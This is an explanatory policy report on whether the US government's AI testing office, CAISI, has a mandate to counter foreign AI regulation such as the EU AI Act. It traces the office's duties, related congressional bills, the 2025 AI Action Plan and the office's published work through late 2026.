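# Does CAISI's mandate include countering foreign AI regulation?

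## What the Commerce Department said in June 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests AI models and helps write voluntary standards for them. One of its six official duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Commerce Department published that wording on June 3, 2025, and it was still on CAISI's web page in late November 2026. The wording is the department's description of its own office, not a law, which limits what CAISI can do with it.

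CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. These standards are agreed specifications for building or testing a technology, and companies usually follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Neither NIST nor CAISI is a regulator. The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing. Under Biden, the institute tested new models and worked with companies on evaluation, and both political parties considered it important. Days before the name changed, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the new name was expected to include "safety", but the name Commerce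 Secretary Howard Lutnick announced did not.

### The six duties

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI one general role, as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Six duties follow, here in shortened form:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards, together with other parts of NIST.
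2. Sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
3. Lead assessments of what American and adversary AI systems can do, of the adoption of foreign systems, and of the state of international competition.
4. Lead assessments of security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control).
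5. Coordinate testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent US interests abroad, by guarding against foreign regulation and by working for US dominance of international AI standards.

Five of these are about testing, security, voluntary standards or coordination with other agencies. Only the last concerns the laws that other governments pass.

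People who summarized the list tended to drop the clause on foreign regulation. A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told an advisory committee about the new name, the role as industry's contact and the office's continued place within NIST, but didn't mention foreign regulation. In January 2026 the House Science Committee summarized the duties in six points, which included the dominance of international standards but not the foreign-regulation clause. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Short summaries have to leave something out, so this is weak evidence about how much the clause matters, but it does suggest that people close to the office saw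 testing as its main job.

### The wording of the sixth duty

The foreign-regulation clause is the first half of a longer sentence, which opens with "Represent U.S. interests internationally". In three of the other duties, the department wrote that CAISI would "lead" some kind of testing or assessment. It did not write that CAISI would lead US policy on foreign regulation. That leaves room for the State Department and the US Trade Representative, which normally negotiate with other governments, to represent the US alongside CAISI.

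"Guard against" is even vaguer. It could cover a technical comment on another country's draft rules, a warning to US negotiators or a meeting with a foreign regulator, and the law in question could be in force or still under debate in a parliament. The department didn't specify what tools CAISI should use or what result it has to achieve. The clause covers "countering" foreign regulation if that means arguing against a rule, but not if it means blocking one.

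Read literally, the qualifier "burdensome and unnecessary" limits the duty to foreign rules that are both, so a burdensome rule that meets a real need would fall outside it. But the department gave no test for either word and did not specify who decides. The phrase can also be read as rhetoric, just as a promise to cut "wasteful spending" need not imply that the speaker has identified which spending is not wasteful. The text alone allows either reading.

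Lutnick's own remark in the same statement leans toward the broader reading of the clause, but it is better evidence of the department's attitude than of what the clause covers. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He was objecting to regulation in general and mentioned no foreign government. His complaint about national security as a pretext seems aimed more at the previous US administration than at anyone abroad. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure by US national security standards.

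Read literally, "American technologies" covers more than AI, so a foreign rule on cloud computing, app stores or computer chips would qualify. The department almost certainly meant only AI, since an AI testing office has no obvious reason to deal with app stores.

The clause about "foreign governments" names no country. The department wrote of "adversary" systems and the systems of "adversaries" in the testing duties, but it did not use that word here, so the clause applies equally to allies such as the EU and South Korea and rivals such as China. Many readers assumed that the target was the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which also binds foreign companies that sell or deploy AI there.

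Under the second half of the sentence, CAISI is to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". "Dominance" is a blunt word for a process that runs largely on consensus among engineers from many countries, but this half is much closer to what NIST has always done. Standards work also gives CAISI a practical way to pursue the first half, because governments often use technical standards to fill in the details of their laws.

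### What kind of mandate this is

The foreign-regulation clause comes from the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to. A government office can also get duties from Congress, in a statute, or from the president, in an executive order.

Executive orders are numbered, appear in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and cite the president's authority to issue them, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. The June 2025 statement has none of these features. The Department of Commerce issued it as a press release, with its public affairs office as the contact. It begins with Lutnick announcing "his plans to reform" the institute "Under the direction of President Trump", but cites no order or law.

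The clause still matters because the Commerce secretary runs the department and can tell an office how to spend its time. CAISI's staff therefore have good reason to treat a published duty as an instruction. To carry it out, they could study a foreign law and publish an estimate of its cost to American developers. They could also brief US trade negotiators, send comments to a foreign regulator, or argue for a different approach in an international standards committee.

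The June 2025 statement gave CAISI no power to impose retaliatory tariffs, conclude trade agreements, exempt American companies from foreign rules, or make another government change its law. CAISI also can't compel companies at home, since its agreements with developers are voluntary. The department chose the statement's wording itself, so a later secretary could delete it without asking Congress.

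### What Congress has proposed

Congress has funded CAISI while still debating whether to write it into law. It appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a small sum for six duties, most of which involve expensive technical work. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward two proposals that would establish CAISI by statute. Neither repeats the foreign-regulation clause in its list of CAISI's duties.

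The narrower one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on June 18 as H.R. 9363. The draft dated two days earlier would have the center's director evaluate the security of AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, and support voluntary standards. Its only passage on dealings with other countries would let the director share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. The draft also states that it gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

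The House Science Committee advanced the bill unanimously on June 25. The committee's record shows that it worked from a substitute text, so the wording it advanced may differ from the draft. Roll Call reported that the bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it.

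The other proposal is far more ambitious. Obernolte wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its section on CAISI runs to 27 duties. Three come near the sixth duty of 2025:

- supporting NIST's efforts to ensure US "leadership" of international AI standards, a milder word than "dominance";
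- working with allies and foreign counterparts so that research and testing of standards are compatible across borders;
- coordinating US participation in international forums on AI standards, evaluations and governance, in consultation with the secretary of state.

Under this draft, CAISI would also license private auditors to check the largest AI developers, and it could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. But it would get no authority over foreign rules.

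Omitting the clause would not forbid the activity. A director who coordinates the US position in forums on AI governance could use them to argue against foreign regulation. H.R. 9363 also allows any other action that the director thinks necessary for the center's work, which includes keeping the United States ahead in AI research. But if either proposal became law as drafted, the clause would still rest on the department's authority alone. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the Great American draft had not reached a floor vote. Bills that fail to become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

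### A new name and the same clause

By November 24, 2026, the office had a new name on its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

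The order defines "super intelligence" (SI) using the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, so SI covers exactly the systems that AI did. It does not adopt the technology industry's usual meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

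NIST's general page on the subject, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* by the day after the signing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment from November 24, uses the new name CAISSI, but older items in the agency's news list still use CAISI. Giella found the same mix of old and new terms at the State and Energy Departments.

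The six duties on the office's page are worded almost exactly as they were in June 2025. "AI" has become "SI" throughout. In the first and sixth duties, "NIST staff" has replaced the Information Technology Laboratory. The executive order does not account for that change, and NIST does not explain it on the page. The clause on foreign regulation is unchanged because it never contained the term "AI", so the order gave no reason to alter it.

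Someone edited the sentence around the clause but left the clause unchanged. This is weak evidence of a fresh endorsement, because the editing looks light and mostly mechanical. The same page still lists the "Department of Defense", which Trump had already renamed the Department of War. More likely, nobody at NIST or the Commerce Department wanted the clause gone badly enough to remove it.

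## Is the clause aimed at the EU AI Act?

Whoever drafted the clause probably had Europe in mind, but this is an inference from the timing and from the Trump administration's earlier statements about European tech rules. Press coverage from June 2025 did little to confirm it.

### How the press and experts read it

Most outlets that mentioned the clause only quoted it. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* listed it among the differences between the new center and the old institute, along with the search for backdoors in adversaries' systems. NBC also reported that it was unclear whether the office's operations would change much. The Verge gave the clause more prominence, presenting the prevention of regulation abroad as half of the office's new focus, alongside national security risks. BTW Media, a small trade site, described the clause as a goal of "reducing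 international regulation". That overstates it, since an office can guard against a few bad rules without trying to reduce the total.

Two outlets interpreted the clause a little, though neither named a foreign country. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* called it a "new international focus" and took "guard against" to mean advocacy on behalf of the US. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) came closest to giving a motive, saying that the administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI at home and was "looking to take that philosophy global".

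The office's international role is only partly new. Nextgov also reported that under Biden, the AI Safety Institute had talked with allied countries about a level playing field for companies that operate globally. A source told Axios that an early draft of the June press release kept international engagement among the responsibilities carried over from the old institute. The published clause changed the purpose of that work from coordinating with other governments to guarding against some of their actions.

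Several accounts omitted the clause. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* covered most of the other duties and described the office's primary role as "more or less the same". CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, focused on China instead. It noted that the two leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had written to Lutnick in late May to stress the institute's value in understanding China's AI progress, and that the announcement endorsed that goal.

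American tech companies stood to gain most from lighter rules abroad, but two of their trade groups didn't mention foreign regulation in the statements CIO Dive quoted. The Business Software Alliance looked forward to sharing what it had learned from earlier work with NIST. The Information Technology Industry Council praised voluntary testing and asked for enough resources for CAISI. The groups may just have been polite about an announcement that was mostly about testing, but they don't seem to have regarded the clause as its main news.

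Among experts, Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, gave the clause the most thought. The day after the announcement, he wrote that it showed the Commerce Department would lead in trade and AI diplomacy and might use the center's work in support. He welcomed this and didn't mention Europe. He was more critical a month later in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which argued that the change put speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term safety. The paper didn't use the clause to support this argument, though it would have helped.

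It is hard to find anyone who said in June or July 2025 that the clause was aimed at the AI Act. Nextgov, Broadband Breakfast, NBC News and Carvão all quoted the clause without mentioning the Act. Readers seem to have inferred the connection themselves, and reporters may have thought it too obvious to state. NBC News, for example, went on to quote Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech about international AI regulation.

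### Why Europe is the likeliest target

No other foreign law fit the description as well in June 2025. Two weeks before the announcement, the law firm King & Spalding (2025) called the AI Act the first binding cross-sector legal framework for AI. The large American developers all operate in the EU, and USLAW Magazine (2025) wrote that the Act forces companies to reassess how they build, deploy and monitor AI. Later that year, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cited the Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as examples of European rules that leave American companies in "a web of foreign compliance obligations".

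The Act can also affect products sold outside Europe. A developer that changes a model to satisfy EU law may sell the changed version everywhere, because maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two. This is called the Brussels effect, and Super Lawyers' *The EU AI Act* predicted that it would extend to AI providers around the world. This gave an administration that wanted light rules at home a reason to care about the Act even where it did not formally apply.

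The timing is also consistent with the clause being aimed at the EU AI Act. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, were due to apply from August 2, 2025, two months after Lutnick's statement. Developers would have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they would also have to test for severe risks and report serious incidents.

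These last requirements overlap with CAISI's own work. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their major models. From August, they would also face compulsory testing in Europe for some of the same dangers. This overlap best explains why the department would give a testing office a duty about foreign regulation. CAISI's staff could judge whether a European testing requirement made technical sense, which most trade negotiators could not.

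The administration had also been attacking European tech rules for months. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance urged world leaders to take a more "deregulatory" approach, CIO Dive reported. He called for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", as quoted by NBC News. He also criticized two EU laws by name, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Fortune (2025) reported that the US then refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development. More than 60 countries signed it.

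Later that month Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American tech companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act. The letter is the strongest evidence from before June 2025, because it concerned the AI Act itself rather than European tech rules in general. It also shows that another part of the US government was already doing what the clause describes before the Commerce Department published it.

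American officials also had some reason to think European rules could still change. Days after Vance warned against "onerous" tech regulation, the EU backed away from planned liability rules that would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), the EU's digital policy chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to cut red tape and boost competition, and denied that the EU was bowing to Vance. She may well be right, but an American official who wanted lighter rules could easily have taken the retreat as encouragement.

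### Reasons for doubt

The department did not name the EU, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the clause has another target, because governments often avoid naming an ally in a complaint. Still, the clause could have been aimed at others. South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, to take effect in January 2026, which requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill the same month, though the lower house had yet to vote on it. The law firm White & Case also lists the G7, the UN, the Council of Europe and the OECD among the international bodies that have issued AI frameworks. Given this activity, a general reference to "foreign governments" made sense even if the drafters thought first of the EU.

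The February memorandum supports the same reading. It covered digital taxes in countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Turkey, so the administration objected to burdens that any foreign country placed on American tech companies.

The word "burdensome" is also weak evidence for any particular target, because Republicans use it about all kinds of regulation. In June 2025 the administration was backing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy in place of differing state rules. The administration was already complaining about regulation in California and New York, and the clause may simply extend that complaint to foreign governments.

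*New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* (Whitford, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex published the day after the announcement, judged that the move did not seem to alter the office's work dramatically. Whitford attributed the change to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they associate with burdensome regulation. The British government had made a similar change in February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. So a government could drop "safety" without objecting to the EU AI Act. But although dislike of the word explains the new name, it does not explain why the department also added the clause about foreign governments.

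The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, written after December 2025, lists the events that made Europeans fear a full American retreat from AI safety. The list includes Vance's speech and the renaming of the institute, but not the clause. If the clause had become a serious irritant in Europe, an article about transatlantic disagreement would probably mention it. The article also notes that the US stayed in an international network for AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the EU.

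OpenAI, one of the companies that the clause would protect, was willing to make use of the EU's rules. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, it recommended that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had a safety agreement with an agency such as CAISI or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice. This suggests that OpenAI found the code tolerable and saw CAISI and the code as two ways of meeting similar demands. It was hardly an endorsement of the AI Act, since OpenAI was trying to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

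These points make it unlikely that the clause is only about the AI Act. They are much weaker evidence against Europe being the main concern, because none of them suggests a more likely target. South Korea's law was narrower and further from taking effect, and Brazil's was still a bill. The US mission's letter about the code of practice has no obvious counterpart in either country.

### Where the readings part

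The two sides are often answering different questions. Whitford was judging the office's work, while the argument that the clause targets Europe is about what the drafters intended. Both can be right, because a Commerce secretary can add a line with the EU in mind and leave the staff running the same tests as before. The two sides do disagree about the clause's target, who was given the job, and what anyone did about it.

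The context points to Europe as the target, though only Lutnick or the people who drafted the statement could confirm what they meant. It is reasonable to say that the clause covers the AI Act and that the Act was probably the main example they had in mind. But the department has not said that the clause is aimed at the Act, and the clause has other uses.

Carvão expected the Commerce Department to lead and CAISI to help, which is more plausible than CAISI leading a campaign against Europe. The events before June 2025 fit his reading. The administration left the institute's staff out of the delegation to Paris, where Vance argued against heavy regulation. Trump's memorandum gave much of the work on foreign taxes and fines to the US Trade Representative, and diplomats in Brussels handled the objections to the code of practice. CAISI also had little standing to lead. As late as 2026, Transformer's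 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's British counterpart, which also has no direct regulatory powers, appeared to have more influence within its own government than CAISI had in Washington.

Nobody could know in June 2025 what CAISI would do, so the early verdicts of "branding" and "more or less the same" were forecasts based on a press release. Evidence that CAISI had commented on a European draft, or that its staff had joined talks about the AI Act, would count against them. A record of model tests and voluntary standards would suggest that the forecasts were about right, whatever the drafters intended.

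## How the clause fits the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration released its much broader AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the Commerce Department published CAISI's duties. The plan criticizes "burdensome regulations" in international AI governance, but it assigns the State and Commerce Departments to argue for a different approach and does not mention CAISI in that passage.

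*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's strategy, lists recommended federal actions under three "pillars". The first is about speeding up innovation, partly by removing regulation at home. The second covers data centers, chip factories and electricity, and the third covers international diplomacy and security. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports more than 90 actions, while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103.

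Three White House officials signed the introduction: the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser but was also secretary of state. Lutnick, who had announced the foreign-regulation clause, did not sign it.

### The passage on international governance bodies

The relevant passage is in the third pillar, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists six bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies:

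- the United Nations;
- the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies;
- the G7;
- the G20;
- the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms;
- the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names.

In the AI Action Plan, the White House supported cooperation among "like-minded nations" in principle, but complained that "too many of these efforts have advocated for burdensome regulations". It also objected to vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas in conflict with American values, and to Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan called for the US to "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches that favor innovation, fit American values and "counter authoritarian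 influence".

China appears only in the complaint about facial recognition and surveillance, so the heading is narrower than the text below it. A proposal for strict AI rules at the OECD, which China has not joined, would still fit the complaint about burdensome regulation. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* presented the passage as a way to counter Chinese influence. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argued that the US was apparently "more annoyed" about regulations and codes of conduct, and noted that the passage had received little attention. The wording supports Tech Policy Press' reading, but the heading gives some support to R Street's, and much of the third pillar is about keeping technology away from adversaries.

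The plan never names the EU, Europe or the AI Act. The closest it comes is a quotation in the introduction from Vance's Paris speech, which warned that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House used the quotation to justify deregulation at home. The G7, which is on the list, adopted a document called a code of conduct in 2023, so the phrase "codes of conduct" need not refer to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though it may remind European readers of it.

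*How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, a commentary on DeepLearning.AI's website, described the plan as an attempt to avoid the EU's "risk-averse regulatory approach". That is a reasonable summary of what the administration wanted for the United States, but avoiding that approach at home is different from trying to change the EU's rules.

The White House was also milder about foreign regulation than about some other disagreements. It recommended only advocacy on international governance. If allies did not follow American export controls, it recommended secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. It also recommended limiting some federal funding for US states with restrictive AI laws.

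### Who was given the work

The State and Commerce Departments jointly lead that advocacy. CAISI is part of Commerce, but so are several larger offices with more experience dealing with foreign governments. One is the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. The menu on its *National SI Center* (2026) page shows that it already offers companies help with foreign trade barriers.

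CAISI has plenty of work elsewhere in the plan. Its name appears in 17 recommended actions, but the White House printed one of them twice, so there are 16 different ones. None concerns foreign regulation. Most are about testing, security and evaluation, for example:

- testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points;
- evaluating the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons;
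- bringing federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to discuss how to build evaluations;
- helping to write technical standards for high-security data centers.

CAISI leads or hosts only four of the 16 actions. In most of the others, it is one of several agencies involved, sometimes with a very small role. For example, one action would revise the government's guides for responding to cyberattacks, and CAISI is included only as an office that security officials should consult.

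In another action, the White House repeated two of the June duties almost word for word, those on security flaws in adversaries' systems and on international competition. Whoever drafted the action had probably seen the June list or worked from the same text. They likely knew about the foreign-regulation clause too, but they did not make it a task for CAISI.

An executive order that Trump signed the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gives even stronger evidence about who was supposed to do this work. It makes the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation regulatory, data, and infrastructure environments" and for analyzing "regulatory measures that may impede the competitiveness of United States offerings".

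The order's instruction to the secretary of state is close in substance to the foreign-regulation clause and, unlike the clause, has the president's formal authority. The secretary is to carry it out in consultation with the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body that the secretary also chairs. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

### Does the plan confirm the clause or narrow it?

The plan makes the clause in the press release seem more deliberate. Because Commerce jointly leads the advocacy, its secretary could ask CAISI to contribute. The White House also wanted American AI standards adopted worldwide, much as Lutnick wanted the US to dominate international standards.

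But the clause matches the plan only loosely, because it is about regulation by foreign governments, while the passage in the plan is about frameworks from international bodies. Most of these bodies issue principles, recommendations or voluntary standards, which bind companies only if a government adopts them. The shared word "burdensome" doesn't show that the two texts are linked either, since the White House also used it in the plan's first pillar about AI laws in American states.

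There is also a good case for the opposite inference, that the plan narrowed CAISI to technical work and left diplomacy to others. The plan names "CAISI at DOC" where it assigns CAISI a task, so CAISI's absence from the governance passage probably means that the work described there was meant for others. The executive order also supports this reading.

Still, a list of recommended actions need not cover everything an office does, and the plan did not withdraw the duties CAISI was given in June. The plan also leaves out CAISI's duty to work on international AI standards, and that would be an odd reason for a center within NIST to stay out of standards committees.

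The plan supports the clause as a statement of policy, but it weakens the claim that CAISI is in charge of that policy. Officials at State and elsewhere in Commerce probably decide which foreign rules to oppose, and CAISI supplies technical arguments when asked. If CAISI did more than that, it would be relying on the June statement rather than the plan.

### Where technical standards meet foreign law

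The White House recommended advocacy in "diplomatic and standard-setting bodies", and CAISI is much better suited to the standard-setting ones. Engineers and other specialists there mostly argue about how to define, measure or test something, whereas opposing a foreign law means asking a government or parliament to drop, weaken or delay a legal requirement.

The EU AI Act connects these activities. The Act sets fairly general requirements. For example, high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to screen job applicants, must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which European standards organizations write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume its system meets the requirements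 the standard covers. The company can prove compliance another way, but that is usually harder and riskier.

The choice of standard can therefore change the cost of complying with the law, even if the law's text stays the same. For example, American developers who already test hiring software with a certain method can reuse their results if the European standard accepts that method, but they may have to test everything again if it specifies a different one.

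American officials have no vote in the two main European organizations that write these standards, CEN and CENELEC. But those organizations can adopt standards from two worldwide bodies in which American experts take part, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. CAISI's staff could argue there for tests that they consider sound and American companies can easily pass. If the European organizations then adopted such a standard, it would serve both halves of CAISI's sixth duty.

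This route has limits. A harmonised standard cannot remove a legal requirement or permit a use of AI that the Act bans. The Commission decides whether to list a standard, and it can write its own specifications if the standards organizations don't produce adequate ones. International standards also tend to focus on how a company manages its own risks, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so European committees cannot always adopt them unchanged.

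Good standards can also make a law easier to enforce. If CAISI helped produce a clear and cheap test, the test would reduce the burden on American companies, but it would also help the EU implement the AI Act. Whether this counts as "guarding against" the Act depends on whether the aim is to reduce the cost of complying or to remove the requirement.

### Exports as a second route

The administration also tried to make foreign countries want American AI, which could give them a reason to keep their rules compatible with it. The AI Action Plan recommended exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day set up the American AI Exports Program to do this. The order's stated aim is for American "technologies, standards, and governance models" to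 be adopted worldwide.

Under the program, groups of companies offer packages that cover everything from chips and cloud services to finished applications. Each group must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to. The government can then support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and other help. The program opened for proposals in April 2026. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in a Department of Commerce announcement at the time that the program would help ensure that AI infrastructure abroad was built on "American technology, standards, and values".

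A government that has bought an American system has a reason to avoid rules that the system cannot meet. This gives the US some influence over regulation without a public dispute. It is also consistent with the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which found that the plan described partner countries largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance. But the program does not exempt sellers from local law. An American company that sells a package in the EU still has to follow the AI Act, and a large customer may be well placed to demand changes from the seller.

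The program took more than a year to produce its first selections. It had received 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 groups in mid-November, Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. By then the program had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's order on "Super Intelligence". American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages, and the chosen packages get faster export control reviews and priority in talks between governments. Another phase, due to open for applications on November 30, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack.

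*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the administration should use the program as a tool of economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If most of the selected deals are of that kind, the program will probably add little to American influence over foreign rules. It is too early to tell, since the first selections are only a few weeks old.

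### The third pillar after one year

Reviews of the plan's first year found more progress on exports and model testing than on the kind of work the foreign-regulation clause describes. The Wilson Center checked the public record up to August 27, 2026, before Commerce had named any export packages. It found that the administration had completed a public administrative step for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

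The Wilson Center's review of the third pillar discussed the export program, CAISI's evaluations and Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on technology supply chains and AI infrastructure. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica summit, where topics included common standards. This was the closest thing in the review to the advocacy the White House had recommended, and the State Department led it. The center did not discuss the effort to oppose burdensome rules in international bodies. That effort may still have happened, because diplomats often make such arguments in private, and the only sign of a successful objection may be a milder text.

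The plan is also an imperfect guide to what the administration did later. Whitford and Dress (2026) reported in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House had departed from it in handling security vulnerabilities. The administration could also have departed from the plan's division of work on foreign rules, and given CAISI a larger or smaller role than the text suggests.

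## What CAISI has done about foreign rules

Since June 2025, CAISI has mostly tested models, written guidance on how to test them and signed agreements with partners. There is no public sign that it has opposed a foreign AI law. Other parts of the Trump administration have often and openly attacked European tech rules, and the EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, but the evidence does not connect CAISI with the attacks or the delays.

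### What CAISI has published

The news list that NIST keeps for the office has about 16 entries from June 2025 to late November 2026:

- Four assess Chinese models, two of them from the company DeepSeek and two from Z.ai's GLM series.
- About six offer guidance or research on measurement and security, or ask the public for comments. Topics include the statistics of test results and the monitoring of AI systems already in use.
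- Three concern work with partners: American AI developers, a nonprofit called OpenMined, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies.
- The other three cover joint work with the UK AI Security Institute, an international network of AI institutes, and an initiative on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user).

As NIST summarizes them, none of these criticizes a foreign law or asks a government to change one. The assessments of Chinese models come closest to foreign policy, but they are about foreign products. They might lead a government to choose American models, but they don't address whether its own rules are too strict.

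The list omits the agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed far more evaluations than it has published. *LLMs on Lockdown*, a newsletter article by Jordamøn (2026), puts the total at more than 40, including some on unreleased models.

CAISI's partners in government also suggest that it focuses on security. It chairs a task force on testing AI for national security risks, which NIST (2026) described in a March presentation. The other members come from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The list of members does not include the State Department or the US Trade Representative.

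### Signs of a wider role

The best evidence that CAISI does act on the foreign-regulation clause is in the same presentation, where NIST listed five focus areas for the center, including one to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The others were spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

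The "international environment" includes foreign regulation, since a law that makes an American model expensive to sell abroad will reduce its adoption, but it also includes exports, technical standards and the reputation of Chinese competitors. The slides about CAISI's projects covered model tests, agent security and guidelines for evaluators, and none was about a foreign law. The focus area therefore shows that CAISI has an international aim, but not that it pursues that aim by opposing regulation.

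A NIST project on "zero drafts" is closer to what the clause describes. Zero drafts are early texts of possible standards, which NIST publishes for comment and plans to submit to standards organizations. The first two outlines cover testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. NIST presented the project as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan's call for advocacy in "diplomatic and standard-setting bodies", but cut the word "diplomatic" from the quotation. It may have done so only to save space on a slide, but the cut is also consistent with NIST seeing standards as its part of the job.

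The AI Act also requires documentation, so such a draft could eventually matter in Europe through the harmonised standards. That was a distant prospect in March 2026, when NIST had released only outlines. The slide also credited the project to NIST as a whole rather than to CAISI.

CAISI's initiative on AI agents includes standards work too. Its stated aims are to let people adopt agents with confidence and to ensure that agents work securely and can interoperate. Early American standards for agents could influence foreign rules in the same way, but those aims would make just as much sense if CAISI's mandate had no clause on foreign regulation.

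### The international network

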